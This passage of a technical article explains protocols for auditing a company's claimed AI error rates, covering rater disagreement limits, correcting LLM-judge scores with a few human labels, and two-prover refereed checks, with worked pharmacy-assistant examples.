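With yes-or-no labels, no protocol can work if the gap is smaller than 2κ. Suppose the two sides' pharmacists may disagree on 5% of answers, and a company claims an error rate of 10%. Its own pharmacists find errors in 11% of answers, so with a = 1 point the auditor must accept. The auditor's pharmacists are stricter and object to those answers and another 5%, for a total of 16%. Now suppose a dishonest company makes the same claim, and its assistant gets the same verdicts from the auditor's pharmacists. Its own pharmacists are stricter still and find errors in 21% of answers. The dishonest company can send the same messages as the honest one, so the auditor can't tell them apart, however many answers it evaluates. If r is below 11 points, the auditor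 would have to reject the dishonest company and accept the honest one, which it can't do. So r must be at least 11 points, and the gap g must be at least 10 points, or twice the 5% disagreement.

For graded scores, Couteau and colleagues prove a slightly lower limit, 2(κ − ργ). When ρ = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, the two limits differ by only 0.2 points. Nobody knows whether an efficient protocol exists for gaps that fall between them.

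### Counting mismatches

The protocol keeps most of the earlier procedure and changes the final comparison.

1. The auditor sends m random questions, and the company states its total score for them. The auditor rejects if the average is more than a + η/8 from the claim.
2. The auditor privately picks one question and uses the tree check to make the company commit to a score for it. It rejects at once if the company's subtotals don't add up.
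3. The auditor scores the same answer. It then draws a random threshold and records a mismatch if exactly one of the two scores reaches it.
4. After q such checks, the auditor accepts if it has recorded at most gq/2 mismatches.

The random threshold makes the chance of a mismatch equal to the difference between the scores. Suppose the pharmacists grade answers from 0 to 4, the company's grade is 3 and the auditor's is 1. Two of the four possible thresholds, 2 and 3, separate the grades, so the auditor records a mismatch with probability 1/2, which is the difference between the scores of 3/4 and 1/4. With yes-or-no labels, there is only one threshold, so step 3 is an ordinary comparison.

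Apart from sampling error, an honest company produces mismatches at a rate of at most κ. A company making a false claim produces them at a rate of at least g − κ. To pass step 1, it must state an average within a distance a of the claim, but the average of the auditor's scores is more than r − κ from the claim. The two averages are therefore at least g − κ apart, so the two lists of scores must differ by at least that much per entry on average. The limit in step 4, g/2, is halfway between κ and g − κ.

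### When the company's help saves nothing

Consider yes-or-no labels with κ = 0.05 and g = 0.15, and allow a 10% chance of error. Honest pharmacists disagree on at most 5% of the checks, a false claim forces disagreement on at least 10%, and the auditor accepts up to 7.5%. Couteau and colleagues prove their guarantee for

m = 32 ln(12/δ) / η² and q = 24g ln(12/δ) / η².

With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the company evaluates about 61,300 answers and the auditor about 6,900. An auditor working alone needs 2 ln(2/δ)/η² labels, or about 2,400, to resolve the same usable gap. With these constants, using the company's help nearly triples the number of answers the auditor must evaluate.

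| Gap g | Mismatch κ | Usable gap η | Company's evaluations | Auditor's checks | Auditor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 61,300 | 6,900 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 170,000 | 6,400 | 6,700 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 383,000 | 11,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 6.1 million | 46,000 | 240,000 |

The ratio of the auditor's checks to the labels an auditor working alone would need does not depend on the usable gap. At a 10% error probability, this ratio is about 19g, so we can prove a saving only when g is below about 0.052. Because g must also exceed 2κ, the two scorers must then disagree on less than about 2.6% of answers.

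The bad result at g = 0.15 comes mostly from loose constants in the formulas. If the company claims a 10% error rate and a is 1 point, an auditor working alone has to distinguish a rate of 16% from one of 21%, which takes about 390 labels by the normal approximation. With the company's scores, the auditor has to distinguish a mismatch rate of 5% from one of 10%, which takes about 190 checks if the company's sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The published formula overstates the number of checks by a factor of 36, while the formula for the lone auditor overstates the number of labels by a factor of six.

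Even with the best constants, the company's help only halves the work in this case, because the auditor has to estimate a rate, as it would alone, instead of searching for a single false score. The help still reduces the number of evaluations because mismatches are rarer than errors, and the count of a rarer event varies less from sample to sample. At g = 0.04 with 1% disagreement, the same calculation gives about 310 checks instead of 1,850 labels, or about a sixth as many.

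As long as κ stays below a fixed fraction of g that is less than one half, the number of checks still grows as 1/g. But disagreement equal to a quarter of the gap multiplies that number by four, and disagreement equal to a third, as in the example, multiplies it by nine. Couteau and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels no protocol can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor.

Much of the work comes from certifying a rate on the company's scale when the auditor has only its own. If the hospital only wants to know how many errors its own pharmacists would find, the company's standards don't matter. At g = 0.15, about 270 labels are enough to answer that without any help, even by the cautious formula. The company then bears the risk that the hospital's pharmacists are stricter than its own, so the two sides should agree on whose scoring the claim refers to before they discuss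 protocols.

### Ignoring small differences

For graded scores, the auditor often needs fewer checks if it records a mismatch only when the two scores differ by more than γ. For example, if ρ = 0, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, then g = 0.21. Under the random-threshold rule, an honest company whose scores always differ from the auditor's by 0.1 produces mismatches in 10% of checks. A false claim produces them in at least 11%, so distinguishing the two rates takes many checks.

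If the auditor ignores differences of up to 0.1, an honest company produces no mismatches. A dishonest company can shift every score by 0.1 without detection, but its scores have to differ from the auditor's by at least 0.11 on average, so the remaining 0.01 has to come from larger differences. Each difference can exceed the ignored 0.1 by at most 0.9, so at least 1.1% of the checks reveal a mismatch, and the auditor only has to distinguish that rate from the honest company's rate of zero.

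The leading factor in the number of checks falls from g/η² = 2,100 to (ρ + η)/η² = 100, a factor of about twenty, but the proof for this variant has a larger constant. At a 10% error probability, the published formulas give about 241,000 checks for the random threshold and 30,600 for the variant, a factor of eight. An auditor working alone would need about 60,000 labels, so here the random threshold increases the work, while the variant roughly halves it. The variant doesn't reduce the order of growth for yes-or-no labels, which have no small differences to ignore.

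### How much raters disagree in practice

Safety evaluations from 2026 report far more disagreement than these protocols can tolerate at a useful gap. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators each judged whether 30 responses violated a given rule. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, and annotators agreed with the judge model 86.7% of the time. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and a judge model decided whether a counsellor's replies about mental health were harmful. The judge model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of about 90 replies and with the other on 80.0%.

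| Who scored | Share of disagreement | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*: two people | 11.1% | 22 points |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: judge and person | 13.3% | 27 points |
| *MHSafeEval*: judge and expert A | 13.2% | 26 points |
| *MHSafeEval*: judge and expert B | 20.0% | 40 points |

If the hospital's pharmacists disagreed as often as the people in *EUDAIMONIA*, the auditor might not catch a company that claimed a 10% error rate when its own pharmacists found 30%.

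Many studies report only Cohen's kappa, which is unrelated to the mean mismatch κ despite the name. Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. We can recover the share of disagreement by multiplying 1 minus Cohen's kappa by 1 minus the chance agreement. The conversion matters because the two measures can rank raters in opposite orders. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge's Cohen's kappa was 0.33 with expert A and 0.39 with expert B, although the judge agreed with expert A more often. Expert A called 90% of the replies harmful, so the judge and expert A would likely have agreed often by chance alone.

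In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two judge models labelled 80 samples as safe or unsafe. For final responses, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between people and 0.74 between judges and people. If half the labels were "unsafe", people would disagree with each other on 16% of samples and with the judges on 13%. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests models in South Asian languages, found kappas between a judge and people from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions, with 0.70 for health misinformation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judge models with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across judges, but for single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An auditor therefore needs a separate estimate of disagreement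 for each criterion.

Automated judges that agree with people about as well as people agree with one another may be good substitutes for human raters, but that level of agreement isn't enough when verification requires both sides to give the same score. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), some pairs of automated safety judges reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.47 or 0.48, so replacing people with programs doesn't make the two sides' scores match unless both run the same program.

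Rare harms produce less disagreement, but the harm rate is lower too. Suppose each side labels 2% of outputs harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. They disagree on about 1.2% of outputs, so the gap has to exceed about 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the harm rate itself. For rare harms, twice the disagreement rate is smaller than the harm rate only if Cohen's kappa is above about 0.75.

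Disagreements can also cancel out. The figures for expert A in *MHSafeEval* imply that the judge missed seven replies the expert called harmful and flagged five the expert called harmless. They disagreed on 12 of 91 replies, but their overall harm rates differed by only 2 points. With expert B, the judge missed four and flagged 14, and the harm rates differed by 11 points. Two scorers can therefore agree much more closely on the average over many outputs than on individual labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* similarly reports that judges gave different absolute rates but generally showed the same trends.

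This cancellation helps an auditor working alone more than one who relies on the company's scores. If the auditor could assume that the two sides' rates differ by at most b, it would need only g > 2b when working alone. With the company's scores, it would need g > κ + b, because it would still have to allow for every honest mismatch. For the judge and expert A, g would have to exceed 4 points without the company's scores and 15 points with them.

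### Estimating the mismatch

The protocol assumes a value for κ without certifying it. If the pharmacists disagree on 8% of answers but the auditor has assumed 5%, an honest company exceeds the 7.5% limit in the worked example and usually fails. A dishonest company can have mismatches in only 7% of checks and usually pass. Assuming too high a value is safer, but the auditor must then accept a wider gap or make more checks.

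An auditor can estimate κ by double scoring, where both sides independently score the same answers. *IndicSafe* did this with a judge model and people on a 5% sample. The company has a reason to push the estimate up, because a higher κ would leave more room for false scores later. So it's better to do the double scoring before the audit, using answers from several assistants and not telling the scorers which company's assistant wrote each one. The auditor can also have each of its own pharmacists score the same answers separately. If the auditor's pharmacists disagree with the company's much more often than with each other, the auditor should find out why before widening the gap.

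Estimating the disagreement rate takes many labels. If the true rate is 5%, the auditor needs about 1,300 double-scored answers to get a 95% upper limit of about 6%. That is more than three times the 390 labels it would have needed to test the 10% claim alone. Small validation studies give much less precise estimates. The 90 comparisons between people in *EUDAIMONIA* are consistent with disagreement from about 5% to 19%, even if we treat them as independent. The estimate is worth making only if the auditor can reuse it for later audits with the same scorers, the same instructions and similar answers.

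Better instructions and majority voting by a panel can both reduce κ. A panel helps because a single pharmacist may judge the same answer differently on different days. Both parties would have to use the improved procedure, though, and a panel of three triples the cost of every evaluation.

### Random errors instead of stubborn disagreement

The 2κ limit comes from assuming that the two sides' disagreements fall in the worst possible places. If a scorer instead makes random mistakes at a known rate, the auditor can correct for them. Suppose 5% of the auditor's labels flip at random. A true error rate of 10% then appears as 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 14%, and the auditor can reverse the calculation. With enough labels, the auditor can make the corrected estimate as precise as needed, so in principle it can detect a gap of any size.

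Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser (2026) study this kind of noise in *Interactive Proofs with Noisy Data*. In Couteau and colleagues' description of the setting, the prover and verifier each have their own noisy view of the data. The noise is persistent, so looking up a wrong entry again gives the same wrong value. If the honest prover's view is free of noise and the noise rate is known, proofs exist for every property that parallel computers can check quickly. In the other cases, including when the honest prover's data is also noisy, some fairly simple properties have no such proof under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results cover many properties besides error rates, but they require the noise to be random.

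Human disagreement doesn't look random in this sense. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge contradicted expert B on 6% of the replies the expert called harmful and 61% of those the expert called harmless. In *IndicSafe*, disagreement was concentrated in ambiguous, political and culturally sensitive prompts. A correction based on a single noise rate would be wrong for both, so an auditor would need evidence about how the errors are distributed before relying on the more favourable model.

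Some conclusions stay the same no matter which few scores change. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider computations that use an outside source of answers, such as human judgements. They call a computation robust if changing up to a share ε of those answers never alters its output. When a computation is robust, the verifier can spot-check the answers instead of obtaining them all. An average isn't robust, because changing any score moves it, but a verdict based on an average can be. If 30% of an assistant's answers are wrong and the hospital's limit is 20%, relabelling any 5% of the answers still leaves the assistant above the limit.

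### When the person checking makes mistakes

Even if both sides agree on what counts as an error, a tired or inexperienced person may carry out a check badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a language model about a claim. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it at the first failed check or when the allotted rounds run out. The paper's guarantee needs two bounds for each round, one on the chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim and one on the chance that the person performs the check wrongly.

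Suppose these bounds are 50% and 2%. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 52%, and five checks with probability below 4%, whatever the model says. A true claim passes all five at least 90% of the time if the model answers adequately. If the person gets 10% of checks wrong, it takes six checks to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all six is then 53%, and adding more checks would lower it.

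Rejecting at the first failure suits a short review in which each check is likely to catch a false claim. A pharmacist who makes mistakes on 2% of answers would pass all 185 of the hospital's checks only 2% of the time, so an auditor making that many checks has to count mismatches rather than reject at the first one.

Zhang and colleagues also ask when splitting a review into smaller checks makes it more reliable. One example is the claim that multiplying two tables of numbers gives a third. A person can check this by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. This takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks met both error targets, but direct multiplication with the same total effort didn't.

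That result depends on assumed levels of mental effort. The paper's simulations also used a language model in place of the person, so they don't show how reliably people perform such checks. There is some evidence that splitting can backfire. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

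## How many human labels can an imperfect judge model replace?

Pharmacists' time is expensive, so the hospital's auditor may want to use a language model as a judge to grade the assistant's answers instead. The judge can score thousands of answers in a day and has no incentive to misreport its grades, but it sometimes grades answers wrongly, and these mistakes don't average out. The auditor can measure the mistakes with a few human labels and correct for them. But if the judge is no better at the task than the assistant, this method can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

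### How a judge reverses a ranking

Suppose the hospital compares two assistants on 1,000 answers each. Assistant B writes long, confident answers even when it is wrong, and the judge accepts many of the wrong ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 850 |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 855 (95%) | 833 (98%) |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 30 (30%) | 90 (60%) |
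| Accuracy according to the judge | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |

The judge agrees with the pharmacists on 92.5% of A's answers and 89.3% of B's, but it picks the wrong assistant. Grading more answers would make B's false lead look more certain. With 1,000 answers each, a standard significance test already gives that lead a p-value of about 0.004. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and people were in "almost perfect" agreement.

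Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's ranking of models can even be exactly backwards. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then marks other models against its own answers. Two better models get the same 80 right. One also gets 5 of the remaining 20 right, and the other gets 15. The judge marks these extra right answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks the models' wrong answers right because they match. The model with 85% true accuracy therefore scores 95%, and the model with 95% true accuracy scores 85%.

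Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, to grade the ten leading models of July 2024, and their ranking changed considerably.

A judge that usually agrees with the ground truth can still rank models in the wrong order. If we know only that it agrees on 90% of each model's answers, it may overstate one model's accuracy by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Its ranking of two models is then guaranteed to be right only if their scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order from the agreement rate alone would require agreement above 99%.

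The pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. In another experiment, a simulated judge had the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, yet it ranked the models almost perfectly. With four options, such a judge gives a model with 90% accuracy a score of about 55% and a model with 80% accuracy about 51%, so both scores are far too low but in the right order.

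Real judges' errors are not random in this way. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judge models for 12 biases, such as favouring longer answers, and reported an overall susceptibility of 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that better judges were less biased. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and still changed 14.7% of those from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

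Removing such biases one by one requires knowing which preferences are biases. For example, longer answers did tend to rank higher on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers. When *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected for length there, the share of the top two answers that it recovered fell from 58% to 52%.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge scores a large number of answers, and pharmacists also score a small random sample of them. The auditor uses that sample to estimate the judge's average error, without needing a theory of what the judge gets wrong.

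Suppose the judge passes 92.3% of a very large number of assistant B's answers. The auditor also has 400 answers that both the judge and the pharmacists have scored. The pharmacists pass 350 of them (87.5%) and the judge passes 378 (94.5%). The judge's pass rate on these answers was 7 points too high, so the auditor subtracts 7 points from 92.3% and gets 85.3%.

That is closer to the true 85% than the pharmacists' own 87.5%. The judge passed more of the 400 answers than it did of the others, which suggests that the sample was easier than usual. The correction takes account of this. We can write it as

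estimate = H + w · (J − J₀),

where H is the pharmacists' average on the labelled sample, J₀ is the judge's average on the same sample, J is the judge's average on the other answers, and w is a weight, so far equal to 1. If the sample is random, J and J₀ are equal on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed w, however bad the judge is.

A bad judge does make the estimate noisier, so the auditor should choose w to suit the judge. Write σ_H² and σ_J² for the variances of single human and judge scores, C for their covariance and n for the number of labelled answers. With unlimited judge scores, J has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

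(σ_H² − 2wC + w²σ_J²) / n.

This is smallest at w = C/σ_J², where it equals σ_H²(1 − r²)/n. Here r = C/(σ_Hσ_J) is the correlation between the judge's and the pharmacists' scores, and no longer the rejection distance of the earlier sections. Without the judge, the variance would be σ_H²/n. So n labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − r²)

labels would be without the judge. At r = 0.7 the gain is a factor of 1.96, and at r = 0.9 it is 5.3. The 1,200 verdicts that the auditor needed alone, by the normal approximation, fall to about 620 and 230.

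These are high correlations for a yes-or-no score. If the assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and the judge fails the same number of answers as the pharmacists do, they disagree on only 5.4% of answers at r = 0.7 and 1.8% at r = 0.9. For assistant B, the judge's correlation with the pharmacists is only 0.51, despite their 89% agreement. The best weight is therefore 0.68, which changes the estimate to 86.0%, and the 400 labels give about the same precision as 540 would without the judge. The weighted estimate happens to be further from the truth in this sample, but over many samples it is closer on average.

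The judge has to score many more answers than the pharmacists. If it scores only as many additional answers as there are human labels, the gain at r = 0.9 is 1.7 instead of 5.3. With ten times as many, the gain is 3.8. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reverses this calculation to find how many human reviews are needed for a given number of judge scores.

Noise in the human labels also limits the gain. Statisticians used this method, in which the judge's score is called a control variate, long before language-model judges existed. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied it to word-overlap scores and similar metrics, and found that people's judgements of the same answer often varied about as much as the true quality varied between answers. With that much noise, even a perfect automatic score can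 only halve the number of labels needed, and a score with a correlation of 0.9 with the true quality gives a gain of 1.7. The metrics tested in the paper reduced the number of labels by 7–13%. Asking people to edit a text until it was acceptable, instead of rating it on a scale, cut the noise to about a third, so better instructions to the pharmacists may reduce the number of labels as much as a better judge would.

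Small samples also create a difficulty because the auditor has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. Arawjo's software adjusts for this and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels. His rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. With unlimited judge scores, those values correspond to gains of 1.67 and 1.25.

### Borrowing a correction from another model

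The auditor could instead measure how often the judge passes right answers and how often it fails wrong ones, then work backwards from its overall pass rate. For assistant B those rates are 98% and 40%, and the calculation is

(0.923 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.85.

The judge's rates depend on the assistant. With the 95% and 70% measured on assistant A, the same formula estimates B's accuracy at 96%, which is a worse estimate than using no correction. The auditor therefore needs new labels for each assistant, unless it has good evidence that the judge treats them alike and can reuse the rates from an earlier audit.

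*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of correction and gives conditions under which PPI-style estimates have strictly smaller variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, and can let these rates vary between kinds of output. This could help if, for example, the judge is reliable about dosage but poor on drug interactions.

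### Why a weaker judge saves at most half

The newest models are the hardest to evaluate this way, because they may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues model this by assuming that the judge agrees with the ground truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. They focus on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. They prove that under these assumptions the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores.

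Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a judge makes 100 mistakes grading them. The most useful such judge fails all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 right ones. The 800 answers it passes are all right, so correctness has zero variance among them. Half of the 200 answers it fails are right, so the variance there is 1/4. The average variance is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. The gain is 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

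The general case can be proved the same way. Let c be the probability that an answer is right, given the judge's verdict on it. The variance that remains once the verdict is known is the average of c(1 − c). The best guess from the verdict about whether the answer is right will be wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The larger of the two is at least 1/2, so c(1 − c) is at least half the best guess's chance of error.

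Let b be the assistant's accuracy. Always guessing that the assistant is right gives an error rate of 1 − b. Because the judge is no more accurate than the assistant, no rule for guessing from its verdicts has a lower error rate. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. The original variance was b(1 − b), so the gain is at most 2b, which is less than 2.

Dorner and colleagues show that when the labelled answers are a random sample, no unbiased estimate that ignores how scores depend on the question has a smaller variance than prediction-powered inference (PPI) with the best weight.

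Most judges of this quality save far fewer labels. If the judge's 100 mistakes are split evenly between right and wrong answers, the gain is a factor of 1.25. A judge that marks one answer in ten wrong at random has no bias on average and agrees with the pharmacists 82% of the time, but it saves no labels. In the earlier example of the reversed ranking, where the two better models were right whenever the judge was, the gain is less than 1%. In such cases it never exceeds 12.5%.

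A better judge can replace more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises to a factor of four, and with a fifth as many it rises to ten. So the limit matters little when a much stronger model grades a weak assistant, or when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. For example, a judge that has the official dosing tables might make far fewer mistakes than the assistant on questions about doses.

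### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations for real judges and calculated the largest gain each correlation allowed. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the gain was above two only when one of the stronger judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was often well below two, even for judges that were more accurate than the model they graded. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it.

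A judge can also state a probability instead of a yes or no, which raised the gain in every case tested on MMLU. With probabilities, the gain from using Llama 3.1 405B as the judge slightly exceeded a factor of two when it graded Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate, but stayed below two when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. The gain stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4. These models are now old, so the measured gains may not hold for current ones, but the proof requires only that the judge be no more accurate than the model it grades.

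### Adding more judges

Taking a vote among several judge models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and that it did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Most of those tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, so the figures may differ for medical advice. An auditor shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as ground truth, and still needs human labels to correct the panel's average.

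### Why an untrusted prover can save more

The company in the spot check may lie, but it has pharmacists and can give the right score for every answer. If the company's and the auditor's pharmacists score alike, a single mismatch exposes a false score, so 185 checks are enough at g = 0.04. A judge model often makes mistakes even when nobody is cheating, so a single mismatch doesn't show that a score was falsified. The auditor has to estimate the net effect of all the mismatches on the average score, and the number of labels this takes grows as 1/g².

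The table assumes an error rate of 15%, a 5% chance of a wrong verdict and unlimited judge scores. The last column uses the spot check with the stricter threshold.

| Gap g | Pharmacists alone | With judge, r = 0.7 | With judge, r = 0.9 | Spot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 100 | 37 | 74 |
| 0.04 | 1,200 | 620 | 230 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 19,600 | 10,000 | 3,700 | 738 |

At a gap of 10 points, a very good judge saves more labels than the company's scores do. At a gap of 1 point, spot-checking those scores takes a fifth as many labels as using the very good judge. But that precision requires paying the company's pharmacists to score hundreds of thousands of answers, while a judge model costs little to run.

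Using the judge with PPI also helps when scorers disagree. The protocol for certifying a rate on the company's scale needed a gap of more than twice the disagreement, so a judge that disagrees with the pharmacists on 10% of answers would need a gap of more than 20 points. PPI estimates the rate that the auditor's own pharmacists would find, so with enough labels it can detect a gap of any size.

An auditor can even apply the correction to scores from a company it doesn't trust. As in the spot check, the company must commit to all its scores before the auditor picks a random sample for its own pharmacists to label. False scores then lower the correlation, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

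## What changes when two competing evaluators check each other?

With a single evaluator, the auditor has to find false scores through its own random checks. A rival evaluator who has scored the same answers can point out false scores to the auditor. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows that if at least one of two evaluators is honest, the auditor may need only one ground-truth verdict, however many answers the evaluation covers.

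Their main task is choosing the better of two models. Suppose companies A and B each offer the hospital a filter that decides which questions should go to a pharmacist. Each company is a prover and wants the hospital to choose its own filter. Write L for a filter's error rate, as before. With probability at least 1 − β, the filter h that the auditor chooses must satisfy

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · min(L(A), L(B)) + η.

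Here ε is a multiplicative slack and η is an additive slack (in earlier sections, η was the usable gap). If ε = 0.1, η = 0.001, and the better filter is wrong on 2% of questions, the chosen filter may be wrong on at most 2.3%. The guarantee has to hold whichever company is honest and whatever the other one does.

### One query settles every disagreement

The simplest protocol works for any list of labels or scores.

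1. The auditor draws random questions and sends them to both companies.
2. Each company labels every question and returns its list.
3. If the lists are identical, the auditor uses them as they are.
4. If they differ, the auditor picks one question on which they differ and has its own pharmacist label it. It discards the list that got this question wrong and uses the other for everything.

The honest company's labels are all correct, so a wrong label identifies the liar. If the lists are identical, both match the honest one.

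Two evaluators could also test the original claim that an assistant has a 10% error rate. At g = 0.04, the spot check took 185 verdicts from the auditor on a list of 21,900 answers. With two evaluators, it takes one verdict on a list of 4,600. The list can be shorter because the surviving scores are all true, so the auditor can use its whole margin for sampling error. Together, the two evaluators do less than half the work that one company had to do before. At g = 0.01, the list grows to 73,800 answers, but the auditor still gives only one verdict, compared with 738 in the spot check.

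Canetti and colleagues consider cases where a single verdict is very expensive. In one example, a researcher compares two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can mean making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope, so whether the comparison takes one experiment or several hundred may decide whether anyone does it.

### Labelling only the questions that matter

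The companies can also do much less work themselves. When both filters give the same output on a question, they are both right or both wrong, so the correct label doesn't affect the comparison between them. The auditor therefore runs both filters on many unlabelled questions and asks for labels only where the outputs differ.

If ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, then, ignoring constants, the auditor draws (1 + 1/ε²)/η = 101,000 questions and keeps the first 101 on which the filters disagree. Both companies label those 101, and the auditor settles any dispute between them with one query. It then picks the filter that was right more often. The auditor can even let the companies run the filters, because it can identify the liar from a dispute over a filter's output just as well as from a dispute over a label.

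The additive slack covers the case where disagreements are too rare to find. If the filters disagree on less than 0.1% of questions, their error rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, and either choice is acceptable. Otherwise, 101,000 questions contain at least 101 disagreements on average.

The multiplicative slack determines how many labels the auditor needs. Let s be the share of questions on which the filters disagree, and u the share of those on which the better filter is wrong. The outputs are yes or no, so exactly one filter is right on each of them. The error rates therefore differ by s(1 − 2u), and the better filter's error rate is at least su. If the worse filter's error rate is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, then

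s(1 − 2u) > εsu, which gives u < 1/(2 + ε).

At ε = 0.1, the better filter is wrong on fewer than 47.6% of the disagreements, and the auditor only has to tell that share from one half. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 labels by the normal approximation, not 101, and so somewhat more than 1.2 million unlabelled questions. (The protocol as printed in the paper divides by η² instead of η, which would turn 101,000 questions into 101 million. The smaller number in the paper's theorem is enough.)

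The table shows how much of the saving comes from the second prover. It uses the same slacks and again ignores constants.

| Help | Slack allowed | Auditor's labels | Each company's labels | Unlabelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Additive | 1,000,000 | – | 1,000,000 |
| One company | Additive | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two companies | Additive | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
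| None | Both | 101 | – | 101,000 |
| Two companies | Both | 1 | 101 | 101,000 |

Without help, an auditor can cut the labels it needs from a million to 101 by accepting a multiplicative slack and ignoring questions on which the filters agree. The two companies save it a further hundred (or 1,200, with realistic constants). That saving is still worthwhile if unlabelled questions are plentiful and each label takes an hour's work. But an auditor comparing two models should look at the disagreements before considering provers.

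### Differences too rare to sample

Without any additive slack, the auditor has to pick the better filter even if the two differ on only one question in a billion. Random sampling would hardly ever find such a question. The companies may know which questions these are, but the auditor can't simply rely on the ones they offer, since each company would choose questions on which its own filter does well.

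Canetti and colleagues solve this with two tools. The first, certifiable sum, establishes the exact total of a very long list of numbers. It is like the tree check, except that the rival evaluator chooses the path.

1. Company A states the total for the whole list and for each half. The auditor rejects if the halves don't add up to the whole.
2. Company B names a half whose stated total is false.
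3. They repeat this within that half until a single entry remains, and the auditor looks it up.

In the earlier example with eight questions, a random path exposed the company's false total at least 25% of the time. A rival who knows the true scores would lead the auditor straight to question 8 and expose the false total every time. If a list had a trillion entries and one was false, the rival could lead the auditor to that entry in 40 rounds, while a single random check would have a one in a trillion chance of finding it.

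The two companies then swap roles, and the auditor uses a total that survives. An honest company's total always survives, because every number it states is true and the rival can only lead the auditor to a correct entry. The whole procedure takes two look-ups. With a single prover, the auditor would have to check nearly every entry to certify an exact total.

Certifiable sample, the second tool, produces a random question from the set on which the filters disagree, and neither company can influence which question comes up. The parties fix an order for the questions, and the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose four questions account for 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the disagreements, and the auditor draws 0.62. The running totals are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so 0.62 falls on the third question. A company names that question, and the auditor uses certifiable sum to confirm that the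 running total is 0.5 before it and 0.8 once it is included.
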